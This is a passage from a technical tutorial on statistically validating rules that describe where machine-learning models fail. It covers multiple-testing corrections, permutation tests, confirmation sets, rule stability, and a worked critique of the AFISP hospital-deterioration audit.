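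A tester who can tolerate a few false rules in a long list can instead control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false rules among those reported. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure ranks the rules from smallest p-value to largest, then multiplies each p-value by the number of rules and divides it by the rule's rank. It accepts the last rule whose result is at most 0.05 and every rule ranked above it. Rules A and B have smaller p-values than Rule C, so Rule C ranks third or lower. Its p-value times the number of rules is 0.12, so its result is at most 0.12/3, or 0.04, and it passes.

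Rule C is therefore on the list because of Rules A and B, although they provide no evidence about camera 3. Each near-copy of Rule A that ranks above Rule C makes it even easier for Rule C to pass. The procedure controls the share of false rules in the whole list, and the rules near the bottom are the most likely to be false. A tester who plans to act on a single rule from the list should use Bonferroni or Holm, or test that rule again on fresh data.

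The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee also requires p-values that are independent or positively related in a certain way. A stricter version by Benjamini and Yekutieli holds under any dependence, but with 10,700 rules it makes each adjusted p-value about ten times larger. Rule C would then pass only if at least 24 other rules had smaller p-values.

Slice Finder uses *alpha-investing*, which works without knowing the number of tests in advance. The tester starts with a budget, say 0.05. Each test puts some of the budget at risk, and each significant result adds to it. Chung and colleagues chose a policy that risks the whole budget on every test, so one non-significant result leaves nothing for the next test. The policy works well if the real weak regions are tested first, so Slice Finder starts with short rules that cover many cases. On census data, they report that alpha-investing and Benjamini–Hochberg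 detected more of the weak groups than Bonferroni did. They describe Bonferroni's false discovery rate inconsistently, so it is unclear whether the extra detections came with a higher rate of false ones.

Alpha-investing also does not account for the fact that Slice Finder preselects rules by effect size on the same data. With an effect-size threshold of 0.5, the program would discard Rules A and B and test Rule C. Its t-test estimates the spread of outcomes from the twelve cases themselves, which gives Rule C a p-value of about 0.003. If the budget is still intact, Rule C passes, even though the program has already computed effect sizes for thousands of rules.

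Ackerman and colleagues use the *hypergeometric test* in FreaAI. It gives the probability that the same number of cases, drawn at random without replacement from the same test set, would contain as few correct outputs as the group does. Their model was correct on 230 of 300 credit records, but on only 14 of the 21 records in one group, or 66.7%. A random draw does at least that badly with probability 0.193, so the program drops the group. The same accuracy in a group of 42 gives a probability of about 0.04, and the program would keep that group. For Rule C the test gives 0.000011, almost the same as before, because 12 cases are a tiny part of 10,000.

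FreaAI does not correct for the number of groups it tests. On those 300 records, its decision trees produced 639 candidates, and the program reported 185 of them. One of FreaAI's examples from this dataset is a group of four people aged 21. The model was right about one of them (p = 0.038), and correcting for just two tests would remove the group. Ackerman and colleagues describe the test as an initial sanity check and leave to future work a correction that allows for overlapping groups.

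### Shuffling the failure labels

Bonferroni multiplies the p-value by 10,700, as if each rule were a separate opportunity for a false positive. But if "night and rain" looks bad by chance, "night" probably looks somewhat bad too, because it includes the same cases. *ATHOS* (2026), which deals with overlapping groups of patients in clinical trials, measures this correlation as the number of shared patients divided by the geometric mean of the two group sizes. For Rules A and B, the correlation is 400/√(400 × 2,500), or 0.4. According to *Alice and the Caterpillar* (2025), Bonferroni misses most real patterns when the number of hypotheses is very large, and resampling methods do better.

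Duivesteijn (2013), in *Exceptional Model Mining*, describes such a method, which Duivesteijn and Arno Knobbe developed for subgroup discovery:

1. Leave the features as they are and shuffle the failure column, so that the 800 failures land on random cases.
2. Run the same search with the same settings, and record the best score.
3. Repeat this many times, say 1,000.
4. Compare the score of each rule from the real data with these best scores.

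Any rule that the search finds in shuffled data is a false discovery, and the best one shows how high a rule can score by chance alone. Rules overlap in the shuffled tables exactly as they do in the real one, so the tester doesn't have to count the rules or estimate their correlations. The method also works for beam searches and decision trees, where the number of rules considered is hard to determine, as long as the tester reruns every step that used the failure column.

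On a dataset of only 24 contact lens cases, a rule needed a weighted relative accuracy of 0.068 to pass at the 5% level and 0.093 at the 1% level. The best real rule had 0.188. Duivesteijn applied the test to up to 1,000 top rules for each outcome in 20 datasets. At the 5% level, all the rules passed on a large census dataset, 45% passed on tic-tac-toe positions, and 7% passed on the contact lens data.

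The simplest p-value is the share of shuffled searches whose best score is at least as high as the rule's. With 1,000 shuffles, all rules that outscore every shuffled search get the same p-value. To distinguish among them, Duivesteijn fits a bell curve to the best scores and reads much smaller p-values from its tail. He justifies this with the central limit theorem, but that theorem applies to averages, and the highest of many scores usually has a longer upper tail than a bell curve. The tiny p-values are therefore useful for ranking rules but unreliable as probabilities.

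Whether a rule can pass depends on the score. Across shuffles, the weighted relative accuracy of a rule covering half of the 10,000 cases varies around zero by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.0014. It exceeds Rule C's 0.0006 in about one shuffle in three, so Rule C cannot pass when compared with the best of 10,700 rules. Rule A passes because its 0.0064 is nearly five standard deviations above zero.

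The *Westfall–Young* method is fairer to small groups because it records the smallest p-value in each shuffled search instead of the best score. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) notes that it can detect substantially more than Bonferroni or Holm when the tests are strongly dependent, but requires more computation. Rule C would pass if the 10,700 rules overlapped enough to produce no more flukes than about 4,300 separate rules.

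Shuffling the whole column of failure labels tests whether failures are related to any feature. This test is too easy once "night" is known to matter. Suppose "night and even-numbered image" covers 1,250 cases with 175 failures. Its failure rate is 14%, the same as for all night cases, and it passes every test against the 8% base rate even though the image number is irrelevant. To test whether rain adds anything at night, the tester can shuffle the failure labels among the night cases only, or compare rainy nights with dry ones. The failure rate is 24% on rainy nights and 12.1% on dry ones, a difference of more than six standard errors, so rain passes this harder test too.

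| Method | What it limits | Rule A | Rule C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Chance of any false rule | Passes | Fails (0.12) |
| Holm | Chance of any false rule | Passes | Fails unless about 6,400 rules rank above it |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Expected share of false rules in the list | Passes | Passes because Rules A and B do |
| Alpha-investing in Slice Finder | Expected false rules divided by expected reported rules | Passes if the threshold admits it | Depends on the threshold and the order of tests |
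| Shuffling, best weighted relative accuracy | Chance of any false rule | Passes | Fails |
| Shuffling, smallest p-value | Chance of any false rule | Passes | 0.12 or less, depending on overlap |

### Why a selected rule looks worse than it is

Even when a rule describes a real weakness, its true failure rate is usually lower than the search's estimate. *Inference for Standard Trial Estimands after Data-Driven Subgroup Discovery* (2026) explains this "winner's curse" for drug trials. A search picks a group because its estimated effect is extreme, so the estimate tends to be too extreme. An ordinary confidence interval then contains the true value less often than its stated confidence level.

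The exaggeration is worst in small groups. Suppose we divide the 10,000 cases at random into 833 groups of twelve. Every group has the same true failure rate, 8%, but there is a nearly three in four chance that at least one group contains five or more failures. A search would report that group with a failure rate of at least 42%. With groups of 400 cases, the highest failure rate among the 25 groups would typically be about 11%.

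The simplest remedy is a *confirmation set* of cases not used in the search. The tester writes down the chosen rules, including their exact cut points, and only then counts the failures they cover in the new data. A high failure rate in the discovery set no longer biases the result, and the tester needs to correct for multiple testing only across the few chosen rules.

Suppose the tester collects another 10,000 cases with the same base rate. Rule A covers 410 of them, and the detector fails on 84, a rate of 20.5% with an interval of 17% to 25%. This confirms that the detector fails unusually often on rainy nights. The tester should report this rate rather than the 24% from the search. Pooling the two sets would give 22.2%, which is still partly inflated by the search.

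Rule C covers 15 of the new cases, 2 of which are failures. That is a failure rate of 13%, with an interval of about 4% to 38%. Two or more failures would occur about a third of the time if the true rate were 8%, and two would not be surprising if it were 24%. The new cases make the 58% from the search look very unlikely, but they neither confirm nor refute Rule C. A report that lists the rule as "not significant" should also print the interval, because readers could otherwise think that camera 3 is fine.

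### How many fresh cases a test needs

A tester can estimate the size of a confirmation set before collecting it. Let *b* be the base rate and *q* the failure rate the test should be able to detect. For a one-sided test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of detecting *q*, the number of cases that satisfy the rule should be about

(1.645√(*b*(1 − *b*)) + 0.842√(*q*(1 − *q*)))² / (*q* − *b*)²

With *b* at 8% and *q* at 24%, this is 0.649/0.0256, or about 26 cases. About 4% of random cases fall on rainy nights, so the tester needs about 650 random cases to get 26 from rainy nights. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) gives the same rule for audits in general, that the total sample must be at least the required subgroup sample divided by the subgroup's share of all cases.

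The formula is an approximation, and exact binomial probabilities show that 26 cases are slightly too few. If the tester confirms the rule when at least five of the 26 fail, the chance of confirming it is 5.2% when the region's true failure rate is 8%, and 78% when the rate is 24%. Requiring at least six failures lowers these chances to 1.5% and 62%. Under the exact calculation, the smallest sample that meets both targets is 32 cases, with at least six failures needed to confirm the rule. Collecting 32 rainy-night cases takes 800 random cases on average, or about 1,000 for a 90% chance of getting at least that many.

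The failure rate measured during the search is probably too high, so it is a poor basis for this calculation. If the true rate is 20% instead of 24%, the formula gives 43 cases instead of 26. Testing several rules also raises the number. With a Bonferroni correction for ten rules, detecting a 24% failure rate takes about 44 cases per rule.

Finding 26 cases that match Rule C by random sampling would take about 22,000 cases. Driving with camera 3 on rainy nights would take much less effort. This oversampling is legitimate if those drives are typical of the rainy nights the system encounters in use. The section on simulators explains why cases from a search that steers towards failures cannot be used for this test.

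### What breaks the tests

A confirmation set becomes less reliable as a team reuses it. If the team tests one harmless rule at the 5% level, the chance of a false confirmation is 5%. If it tests 20 independent harmless rules, the chance of at least one false confirmation is 64%. Adjusting a rule after seeing its result, for example by widening "camera 3" to "camera 3 or 4", turns the confirmation set into a second discovery set. *meval* (2025) warns against the related practice of choosing which groups to test after inspecting the results. A team can reduce these risks by deciding in advance how many rules it will test on the set and correcting for that number, or by saving part of the data for a final check. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (2026) presents a method for testing a sequence of suspected model behaviours, but leaves reused data and modified hypotheses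 as open questions.

Stopping when the result looks favorable has the same effect. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a tester who keeps recomputing an ordinary p-value as cases arrive will eventually reject the null hypothesis even if it is true. The tester must fix the number of cases beforehand or use a method designed for continuous checking.

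All the calculations so far also assume that cases are independent, but consecutive video frames are not. If Rule C's seven failures are seven frames of the same pedestrian, they provide evidence closer to that of one failure than of seven. For larger groups, a standard approximation multiplies the variance by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of frames per drive and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of two frames from the same drive. If Rule A's 400 cases came from 20 drives with 20 frames each, and *ρ* were 0.2, the variance would be 4.8 times as large. The 400 frames would provide about as much information as 83 independent ones, and the interval would widen from 20%–28% to 16%–34%.

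Correlated cases can also produce a false confirmation. If frames from one drive are in both the discovery set and the confirmation set, a fluke of that drive will appear in both. Testers should therefore split the data by drive, or by patient in medical data. In *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization*, Gustafsson, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) had 540,372 heart recordings from 225,824 patients. They put each patient in only one of their data sets and used at most one recording per hospital visit for validation and testing. A patient with several visits could still contribute several test recordings. A tester who wants to keep all the frames can instead resample or shuffle whole drives.

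A significance test that treats repeated runs on the same cases as independent would overstate the evidence for a failure region. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), a program that silences false alarms made dangerous errors in 16 of 213 cases without a usable pulse signal and in 180 of 6,133 cases with complete signals. The paper reports these counts without a significance test because the same alarms recur across the runs.

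Another mistake is to test a rule on the data used to find it, as though the rule had been proposed in advance. Dividing the data after the search does not help, because the search has already used both halves. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), on failure audits for language models, allows many kinds of program to propose candidate explanations, provided that validation is separate from any step that used the outcomes to propose them. A tester without separate data can still use Bonferroni or shuffling, but the correction must cover the whole search, including any features or cut points chosen after looking at the failures.

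### Bounds that hold for every group at once

A confirmation set gives trustworthy results only for the rules that someone chose to test on it. *Simultaneous bounds* cover every group in a collection, so a reader can pick any group after seeing all the results and still rely on its bound, provided the collection was fixed in advance.

The Bonferroni correction provides a simple version. With the error probability set to 0.05/10,700 for each rule, the exact binomial lower bounds from the discovery data are 15% for Rule A's true failure rate and 7% for Rule C's. All 10,700 bounds hold simultaneously with at least 95% confidence. Rule A's failure rate is therefore clearly above the base rate of 8%, but Rule C's may not be.

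Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, obtain bounds that take the overlap between groups into account. They use the *bootstrap*, which imitates the collection of new data by drawing cases from the existing data with replacement. The next section describes a hospital audit that also relies on a bootstrap test. In the method of Cherian and Candès, the program

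1. draws a new sample of the same size from the audit data,
2. computes how far each group's error rate has moved from its original value,
3. scales these differences by group size and records the largest,
4. repeats this many times and finds the value that the largest difference exceeds in only 5% of the samples,
5. turns that value into a margin of error for each group, wider for small groups.

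Without the scaling in step 3, a few tiny groups would dominate the maximum and make the margins uselessly wide for everyone else.

The method needs only the model's outputs on data held out from training. It assumes independent cases from the population of interest, a bounded measure such as failure or success, and a collection of groups that is not too complex in a technical sense. Intervals and rectangles qualify, even in infinite number. The guarantee is exact only in the limit of large samples. In a simulation with nominal 90% bounds, all the bounds were correct in 84% of trials with 100 cases, 81% with 200, and 88% with 1,600. With a few hundred cases, a nominal 90% is therefore best treated as somewhat less.

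Cherian and Candès use a looser standard for flagging weak groups because they consider a false flag less harmful than a false assurance that a group is fine. They compute a p-value for each group and apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They prove that this controls the false discovery rate in large samples, even when groups overlap, if the outcome is either failure or success, the comparison rate is known in advance, and no group is vanishingly small. Benjamini–Hochberg is therefore reasonable for failure rules, even though they overlap.

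They applied it to the records of 6,781 people with COMPAS risk scores. For every combination of race, sex and age group, they tested whether the false-alarm rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, and allowed 10% of the flags to be false. The flagged groups included nearly every group under 25, so the problem affected young defendants in general. The 5-point tolerance avoids flagging trivial differences, which can be statistically significant in large datasets.

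Later methods either test something different or rely on different assumptions. *meval* compares each group with cases that differ from it in every defining attribute, using a permutation test and Holm's correction. For "night and rain", the comparison group would be dry daytime cases, so the result would not show how much rain or darkness contributes alone. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) also combines a tolerance with Benjamini–Hochberg, but the theorem behind its main test assumes that the groups do not overlap and that the reference value is known in advance. Rules from a search usually overlap, so it usually does not apply to them.

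*Chiseling* (2025) aims to use the data more efficiently than a fixed split does. It starts with the whole population and repeatedly cuts part of it away. Each cut may be guided only by the outcomes of cases already outside the region, so the cases still inside can serve as fresh test data. In the driving example, a tester could remove the daytime cases and use their failures to decide where to cut next, without looking at any night-time outcome. At each stage, the method can use part of its total error allowance to test the current region, and it stops at the first significant result. It yields one region instead of a list, and it requires independent cases.

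### Testing while the cases come in

Labelling cases is often expensive, and testers prefer to decide as they go which cases to check next and when to stop. Zhou and colleagues keep the test valid under these choices by treating it as a series of bets. The tester starts with one unit of money and bets on each new case before seeing the outcome, at odds that would be fair or unfavourable if the system met its target. If the money ever reaches 20 units, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the system meets its target. The chance of a false rejection is at most 1/20, no matter when the tester stops.

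In a test of 24% against 8%, each failure multiplies the money by 0.24/0.08, or 3, and each success multiplies it by 0.76/0.92, or about 0.83. If the true rate is 8%, the average multiplier is exactly 1, so no strategy makes money in the long run. If the true rate is 24%, reaching 20 units takes roughly 25 to 30 cases, about as many as a fixed-size test needs. On the invented confirmation data, the money for Rule A would pass 20 units long before the 410th case. The money for Rule C would be about 0.75 units after its 15 cases, close to where it started. The tester could keep adding rainy nights with camera 3 until the result was clear, which an ordinary test does not allow.

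The tester may also switch regions between bets, but then reaching 20 units shows only that at least one sufficiently large group fails too often, not which one. To confirm a particular rule, the tester must bet on that rule alone, and must correct for the number of rules if several have their own series of bets.

Zhou and colleagues tested the approach on a language-model pipeline that extracts social information from clinical notes. The pipeline agreed with human annotators on 88% of 2,268 items, but on only 58% in the worst of the 28 categories. An automated tester that chose cases by their text, without access to the categories, learned to concentrate on the weak categories. In a separate simulation, a tester that was given the weak group in advance needed only 15 to 25 cases to detect the weakness.

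Their framework also defines what it means for a system to pass. Before the audit, the tester sets the number of cases within which the search should find a weak region. If the search is still landing on cases where the system does well after that many, the tester can use a second series of bets to establish that the search has failed. In the simulations, testers with a fixed sampling plan often missed a real weak region, and the system passed. Passing is evidence that no weak region exists only if the search would have found one had it existed. Zhou and colleagues prove this link only for searches that are certain to find a weak region as the number of cases grows without limit.

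## Reducing many overlapping rules to a short list

"Night and rain" passes the significance tests of the previous section, and so will many rules that cover nearly the same cases. For example, "Night and rain and not camera 3" covers 388 cases with 89 failures, a failure rate of 22.9%. Its weighted relative accuracy is 0.0058, just below Rule A's 0.0064. If the table also has columns for wipers, headlights and road surface, each adds more versions. As Manuel Proenca explains, a search for the *k* best rules scores each rule on its own, so it often returns several rules for the same region. Significance tests can't shorten such a list, because near-copies of a real finding are also real findings.

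### Why another sample gives another list

Suppose "night and wet road" covers 420 cases with 97 failures, and that 380 of those cases and 90 of those failures also fall under Rule A. Rule A has 64 more failures than it would at the base rate, and the wet-road rule has 63.4 more. Replacing a few cases could reverse their ranking. A covering program would then start with a different rule and remove different cases, which can change every later rule.

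*SIRUS* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2019) cites Leo Breiman's observation that removing only 2% to 3% of the training data can produce a quite different decision tree. Continuous features make this worse, because two trees grown on independent samples almost never split a feature at exactly the same value, so they share no identical rules. *Interpretable Random Forests via Rule Extraction* (Bénard, Biau and colleagues, 2020) reports that RuleFit and Node harvest, which take their rules from large collections of randomly grown trees, return different lists even when run twice on the same data.

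A common measure of stability is the Dice–Sørensen index, which is twice the number of rules that two lists share, divided by the total number of rules in both. If a list of six rules and a list of eight have five in common, the index is 10/14, or 0.71. The index counts "night and rain" and "night and wet road" as completely different, although they share 380 of the 440 cases they cover between them, so it helps to compare the covered cases too. If the cases stay the same while the descriptions change, the region is stable, but the data are not enough to determine whether rain or the wet road is the better description.

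### Dropping rules that add nothing

A longer rule should be listed separately only if its failure rate is clearly higher than that of every shorter rule it contains. "Night and rain and not camera 3" does not qualify, because its rate is lower than Rule A's. Rule C, which adds camera 3 to Rule A, has a rate of 58.3%, compared with 24% for Rule A. But a random draw of 12 of the 400 rainy-night cases would include seven or more failures about one time in a hundred, so Rule C's higher rate is weak evidence after a search over so many rules. Rule C belongs in a note under Rule A, as something to check.

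Sometimes a shorter rule should be dropped because a longer, more specific version of it accounts for all of its excess failures. To check this, the tester removes the cases covered by the longer rule and recomputes the shorter rule's failure rate. "Night" without the rainy cases still has a failure rate of 12.1%, well above the daytime rate, so "night" stays on the list.

Comparing longer and shorter rules doesn't help with "night and wet road", since neither it nor Rule A contains the other. The tester has to choose rules jointly. Suppose the search also found "day and low sun", with 300 cases and 54 failures. That is only 30 more failures than the base rate predicts, so on its own the rule ranks far behind the wet-road rule. But together with Rule A it covers 150 failures, compared with 103 for Rule A and the wet-road rule.

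A covering program picks the low-sun rule second because it removes Rule A's cases before choosing the next rule. A variant keeps those cases but gives them less weight, so that the program can still find a different fault that partly overlaps Rule A. Which rule comes second then depends on the weight. If each case under Rule A counts half, the wet-road rule still has 33.6 excess failures and comes second. The low-sun rule overtakes it only when the weight is below about 0.44.

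Whether the rules are ordered also affects how people can read them. In an ordered list ("if night and rain, else if day and low sun, else"), exactly one line applies to each case. In an unordered set, each rule can be read alone, but Manuel Proenca points out that someone has to define what happens where rules overlap.

### Choosing a list by its description length

Manuel Proenca's thesis uses the *minimum description length* principle, which settles both which rules to keep and when to stop. Imagine sending the failure column to someone who already has the features. The best list is the one that minimises

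bits to write down the rules + bits to write down the failures, given the rules

An outcome with probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. Without any rules, each of the invented detector's failures takes 3.64 bits and each success 0.12, for a total of 4,022 bits over the 10,000 cases. If the message begins with Rule A, the sender can use a failure rate of 24% for rainy nights and 7.3% for everything else, and the total drops by 73 bits to 3,949. This reduction is far larger than the number of bits needed to state the rule. The 40 possible conditions form 780 pairs, so naming a pair takes log₂ 780, or 9.6 bits, and recording the rule's failure rate takes a few more.

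| Rule | Bits saved | Bits to name it |
|---|---|---|
| A: night and rain, as the only rule | 73 | 9.6 |
| Day and low sun, after A | 28 | 9.6 |
| Night and wet road, after A | 3.3 | 9.6 |
| C: night and rain and camera 3, placed before A | 4.8 | 13.3 |

The list therefore consists of Rule A and the low-sun rule. The near-copy and Rule C would each add more bits than they save, the near-copy because Rule A already accounts for most of its failures, and Rule C because it covers so few cases. Counting the bits needed to name a rule also partly corrects for multiple comparisons. With 2,000 conditions instead of 40, naming a pair would take 21 bits, and the low-sun rule would barely save more bits than it adds. However, the result depends on how the rules are encoded, and the chosen rules still need to be tested on a confirmation set.

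### Keeping rules that recur

The most direct remedy for instability is to repeat the search on many resampled versions of the data and keep the rules that return. SIRUS, the program of Bénard and colleagues, builds this into the learning:

1. Allow each numerical feature to be cut only at fixed points, normally those that divide the cases into ten equal groups.
2. Grow thousands of small decision trees, each on a random sample of the cases, with a random selection of features available at every split.
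3. Turn every node of every tree into a rule, and count the share of trees that contain it.
4. Keep the rules whose share exceeds a threshold, *p*₀.
5. Drop any rule whose output is an exact linear combination of the outputs of more frequent rules.

SIRUS classifies a new case by averaging the probabilities from the remaining rules. It usually sets *p*₀ by cross-validation to find the shortest list, of at most 25 rules, that predicts about as well as the best one.

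Bénard and colleagues compared SIRUS with other rule learners on 19 public datasets. They repeatedly left out a tenth of the data and measured the average share of rules that two runs had in common. This share ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 for SIRUS, from 0.09 to 0.69 for RuleFit, and from 0.04 to 0.84 for RIPPER. They gave the other programs the same ten-part division of the features as SIRUS, and the tree-based ones would have scored close to zero without it. Any two of these runs share eight-ninths of their training cases, so the lists would agree less if they came from separately collected samples.

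One example applies SIRUS to a problem close to the search for failure rules, except that the failures are in manufactured parts rather than a model. The data contain 590 measurements for each of 1,567 semiconductor parts, 104 of which failed a line test. SIRUS returned six rules and ranked the parts almost as well as a full random forest (AUC of 0.70 against 0.71), while a single pruned tree did hardly better than guessing. One rule covers 314 parts, of which 16.6% failed. Another covers 383 parts, made up of those 314 and others that exceed a limit on a second measurement. Both rules stay on the list because step 5 removes only exact redundancy.

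Selecting rules by how often they recur also favours short ones, because each added condition is another choice that a different sample can change. Bénard and colleagues describe a model of ozone levels in Los Angeles in which "temperature below 65°F" appeared in 29% of the trees, while the most frequent rule with two conditions appeared in 6.3%. This preference helps filter out failure rules that are flukes, but it also makes the rule for a real fault less likely to be selected if it needs three conditions.

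A rule that recurs across resamples may still reflect chance in the original data. If camera 3 happened to have seven bad images there, most resamples will contain several of them. Neher and Wolfson (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance*, grow trees to find patients for whom a medical risk score is too high or too low. Besides a test on independent data, they suggest checking whether the pattern persists when the smallest groups are left out or the risk model is built differently. In six models of death after a heart attack, age, sex, blood pressure and a grade of heart failure were consistently associated with differences in performance. When the exact rules keep changing, a tester may be able to report only the features that recur in them.

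### The AFISP audit

Subbaswamy, Sahiner and colleagues (2024), in *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups*, present a complete audit that uses SIRUS. They call their method AFISP. The model they audit predicts which hospital patients will deteriorate outside intensive care. They built the model to imitate the Advanced Alert Monitor, a system used at other hospitals, so the results are not evidence about the original. They trained the model on data from one hospital and tested it on 60,998 patient encounters from five hospitals in the Johns Hopkins network. Its overall AUC (AUROC in the paper) was 0.986.

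The rules could use 91 features, including more than 80 illnesses, age, sex, and the circumstances of admission. The audit had five steps:

1. Set the lowest acceptable AUROC. The team used 0.944, the overall result of a baseline model that played the part of an existing system.
2. Predict the model's error for each patient from the 91 features, and find the share of patients with the highest predicted errors whose AUROC falls below 0.944. This was roughly the worst tenth.
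3. Train SIRUS to distinguish the worst tenth from the other patients, with up to three features per rule.
4. Keep rules whose AUROC is significantly below 0.944 after Holm's correction.
5. Drop rules with an effect size below 0.4, and report the rest.

Step 2 of the code released with AFISP divides the patients into ten parts by default and predicts the errors in each part with a program trained on the other nine. A patient therefore does not enter the worst tenth just because the model was wrong about that patient. The AUROC in the worst twentieth was 0.919.

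SIRUS thus learned to describe the worst tenth, not the model's errors directly, and it did so imperfectly. At a setting that caught 80% of the worst tenth, it correctly excluded 86.3% of the others. Since the others are nine times as numerous, only about 39% of the patients it picked out belonged to the worst tenth. That is why step 4 matters, as it measures the model's performance again within each rule. These 13 groups remained:

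| Row | Group | Patients | AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anemia and nonspecific lung disease | 562 | 0.81 (0.78–0.84) |
| 2 | Nonspecific lung disease and hypoxemia | 310 | 0.82 (0.77–0.86) |
| 3 | Sepsis and acute respiratory failure | 306 | 0.83 (0.79–0.87) |
| 4 | Sepsis and anemia | 606 | 0.85 (0.82–0.88) |
| 5 | Acute respiratory failure and no bronchitis | 1,095 | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) |
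| 6 | Nonspecific lung disease and hypoxemia | 1,468 | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) |
| 7 | Acute respiratory failure | 1,137 | 0.89 (0.88–0.91) |
| 8 | Sepsis | 1,361 | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |
| 9 | Hypoxemia (low blood oxygen) | 1,587 | 0.91 (0.90–0.93) |
| 10 | Nonspecific lung disease, not admitted from the emergency department | 468 | 0.92 (0.90–0.94) |
| 11 | Nonspecific lung disease and no infection | 422 | 0.92 (0.90–0.95) |
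| 12 | From a nursing facility, admitted from the emergency department | 2,196 | 0.93 (0.91–0.94) |
| 13 | From a nursing facility | 3,035 | 0.93 (0.92–0.94) |

Thirteen rules are few enough to read, but some still repeat others. Row 5 contains 96% of the patients in row 7 and has the same AUROC, so the condition "no bronchitis" adds nothing. The emergency department condition in row 12 adds nothing either. Anemia does add something, because the model performs clearly worse on patients with sepsis and anemia than on sepsis patients in general. The code released with AFISP has no step that compares a rule with shorter ones.

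### Thirteen groups or 748

Subbaswamy and colleagues also ran Slice Finder, which tests combinations level by level, on the same patients. From 34,716 candidates with at most two features, it returned 748 groups, many containing largely the same patients. Most resembled at least one of AFISP's 13 groups, and the few clusters that didn't resemble any of them had an AUROC of about 0.9 or more. The 748 can't strictly be a superset of the 13, as the paper calls them, because Slice Finder ran with a minimum group size of 400, and two of the 13 (rows 2 and 3) have 310 and 306 patients.

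A test with a known answer used generated data with ten yes-or-no features. Half of the labels were reversed at random in a group defined by two of the features. The group made up a quarter of the data, so it was not hard to find. The paper reports that, over 50 repetitions, Slice Finder found the group 94.6% of the time and AFISP found it 83.4% of the time (p = 0.073 for the difference).

Neither percentage is possible with 50 repetitions, which can only give multiples of 2%. Both are exactly the midpoints of Wilson intervals for 49 and 43 successes out of 50, so the actual recovery rates must have been 98% and 86%. The published p-value also comes from the midpoints. The same test on the counts gives 0.027, and Fisher's exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers of misses, gives 0.059. Slice Finder is probably more reliable than AFISP with only ten features. AFISP's advantage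 is speed, since its running time grew much more slowly as the number of features increased to 5,000.

### Checking the published table

The paper gives a corrected p-value below 0.0001 for every row, yet the interval for row 11 runs from 0.90 to 0.95, which includes the threshold of 0.944. The code released with AFISP computes such an interval by drawing 100 bootstrap samples of the group's patients, calculating the AUROC of each, and cutting off the lowest and highest 2.5% of the values. An upper limit of 0.95 therefore means that about three or more of the 100 values were above the threshold, which does not fit a p-value below 0.0001.

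The explanation is probably the z-test that the team applied to the 100 resampled values. A 95% interval spans about four standard deviations, so the standard deviation of the values in row 11 is about 0.013. The group's AUROC is 0.024 below the threshold, or 1.9 standard deviations, which corresponds to a one-sided p-value of about 0.03. But a z-test that treats the 100 values as independent measurements divides the standard deviation by 10, the square root of 100. The gap becomes 19 standard errors, and the p-value is practically zero. With 10,000 resamples of the same patients, it would be 190 standard errors. Such a test measures the precision of the resamples' average, not how much the AUROC would vary among new patients.

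By the same rough calculation, rows 1 to 9 are more than four standard deviations below the threshold, so they would pass a proper test. Rows 10 to 13 are only about 1.8 to 2.7 standard deviations below it, and the rounded figures are too imprecise to show whether any of these four would pass after a correction for at least 13 tests.

Rows 2 and 6 have the same description but 310 and 1,468 patients, so at least one description is wrong. Row 2 may have lost a third condition, since the search allowed three and no description in the table has more than two. A missing "no" before "lung disease" would not explain the difference. Row 9 has 1,587 patients with hypoxemia, so if 310 of them have lung disease, 1,277 do not, which doesn't match the 1,468 in row 6. The program also did not list one rule twice, because the released code discards duplicate rules.

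Other details suggest that the paper mixes versions of the analysis. It gives the share of patients in row 13 as 4.4%, but 3,035 out of 60,998 is 5.0%. The lower figure fits a dataset of about 68,000 patients, a number that appears in the methods section. A figure caption calls the group in row 1 "subgroup 2". The released code tests whether individual errors are larger inside a group than outside it, with an effect-size limit of 0.3, so running it does not repeat the published test. As of May 2026, the PubMed abstract of *A data-driven framework for identifying patient subgroups* had no correction notice.

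### Which findings survive

The main finding holds up. The model is worse at identifying who will deteriorate among patients with sepsis, acute respiratory failure or hypoxemia, and among those with both anemia and lung disease. It does even worse when sepsis is combined with anemia or respiratory failure. For lung disease with hypoxemia, the AUROC is well below the threshold in both rows, but it is either 0.82 or 0.89, depending on which description is right. Rows 10 and 11 and the two rows on nursing facilities each need a new test.

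The sizes of the gaps are less certain because the audit had no separate data to confirm them. *Divisi* (2025), an interactive tool for exploring subgroups, keeps separate data for re-ranking the groups it finds. Such data is still needed with SIRUS, because its trees resample the patients but keep the same division into worst tenth and others. A rule that recurs across the trees therefore does not show that a new sample would produce a similar worst tenth.

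A low AUROC also doesn't show that a better model is possible. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) points out that even models that predict as well as possible for every group generally perform better on some groups than others. Most patients in the hospital are easy to tell apart from those about to deteriorate, but patients with sepsis and respiratory failure are all seriously ill, so it is harder to tell which of them will deteriorate. The threshold of 0.944 is the baseline model's result for all patients, not for this group. The baseline may score even lower than 0.83 on these patients, so replacing it with the new model could still help them.

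## Checking what people conclude from a rule

Engineers act on what they think a rule means. If a team reads the rule "night and rain" as "bad weather", it may spend a month collecting images of fog, even though fog may give the detector no trouble. Calling a rule interpretable is therefore a claim about its readers, which a tester can check by finding out whether people who have read the rule believe something true about the system.

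It helps to check three properties of a rule separately: whether it is short, whether readers agree on which cases it covers, and whether the system does worse on those cases taken together. "Difficult lighting" is short, but two readers will sort the same hundred images differently. "Even-numbered image" is short and unambiguous, but the detector does no worse on the images it covers. A rule with seven conditions may be unambiguous and cover cases where the system does worse, but still be too long for a driver to remember.

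### Fifteen readers and 180 descriptions

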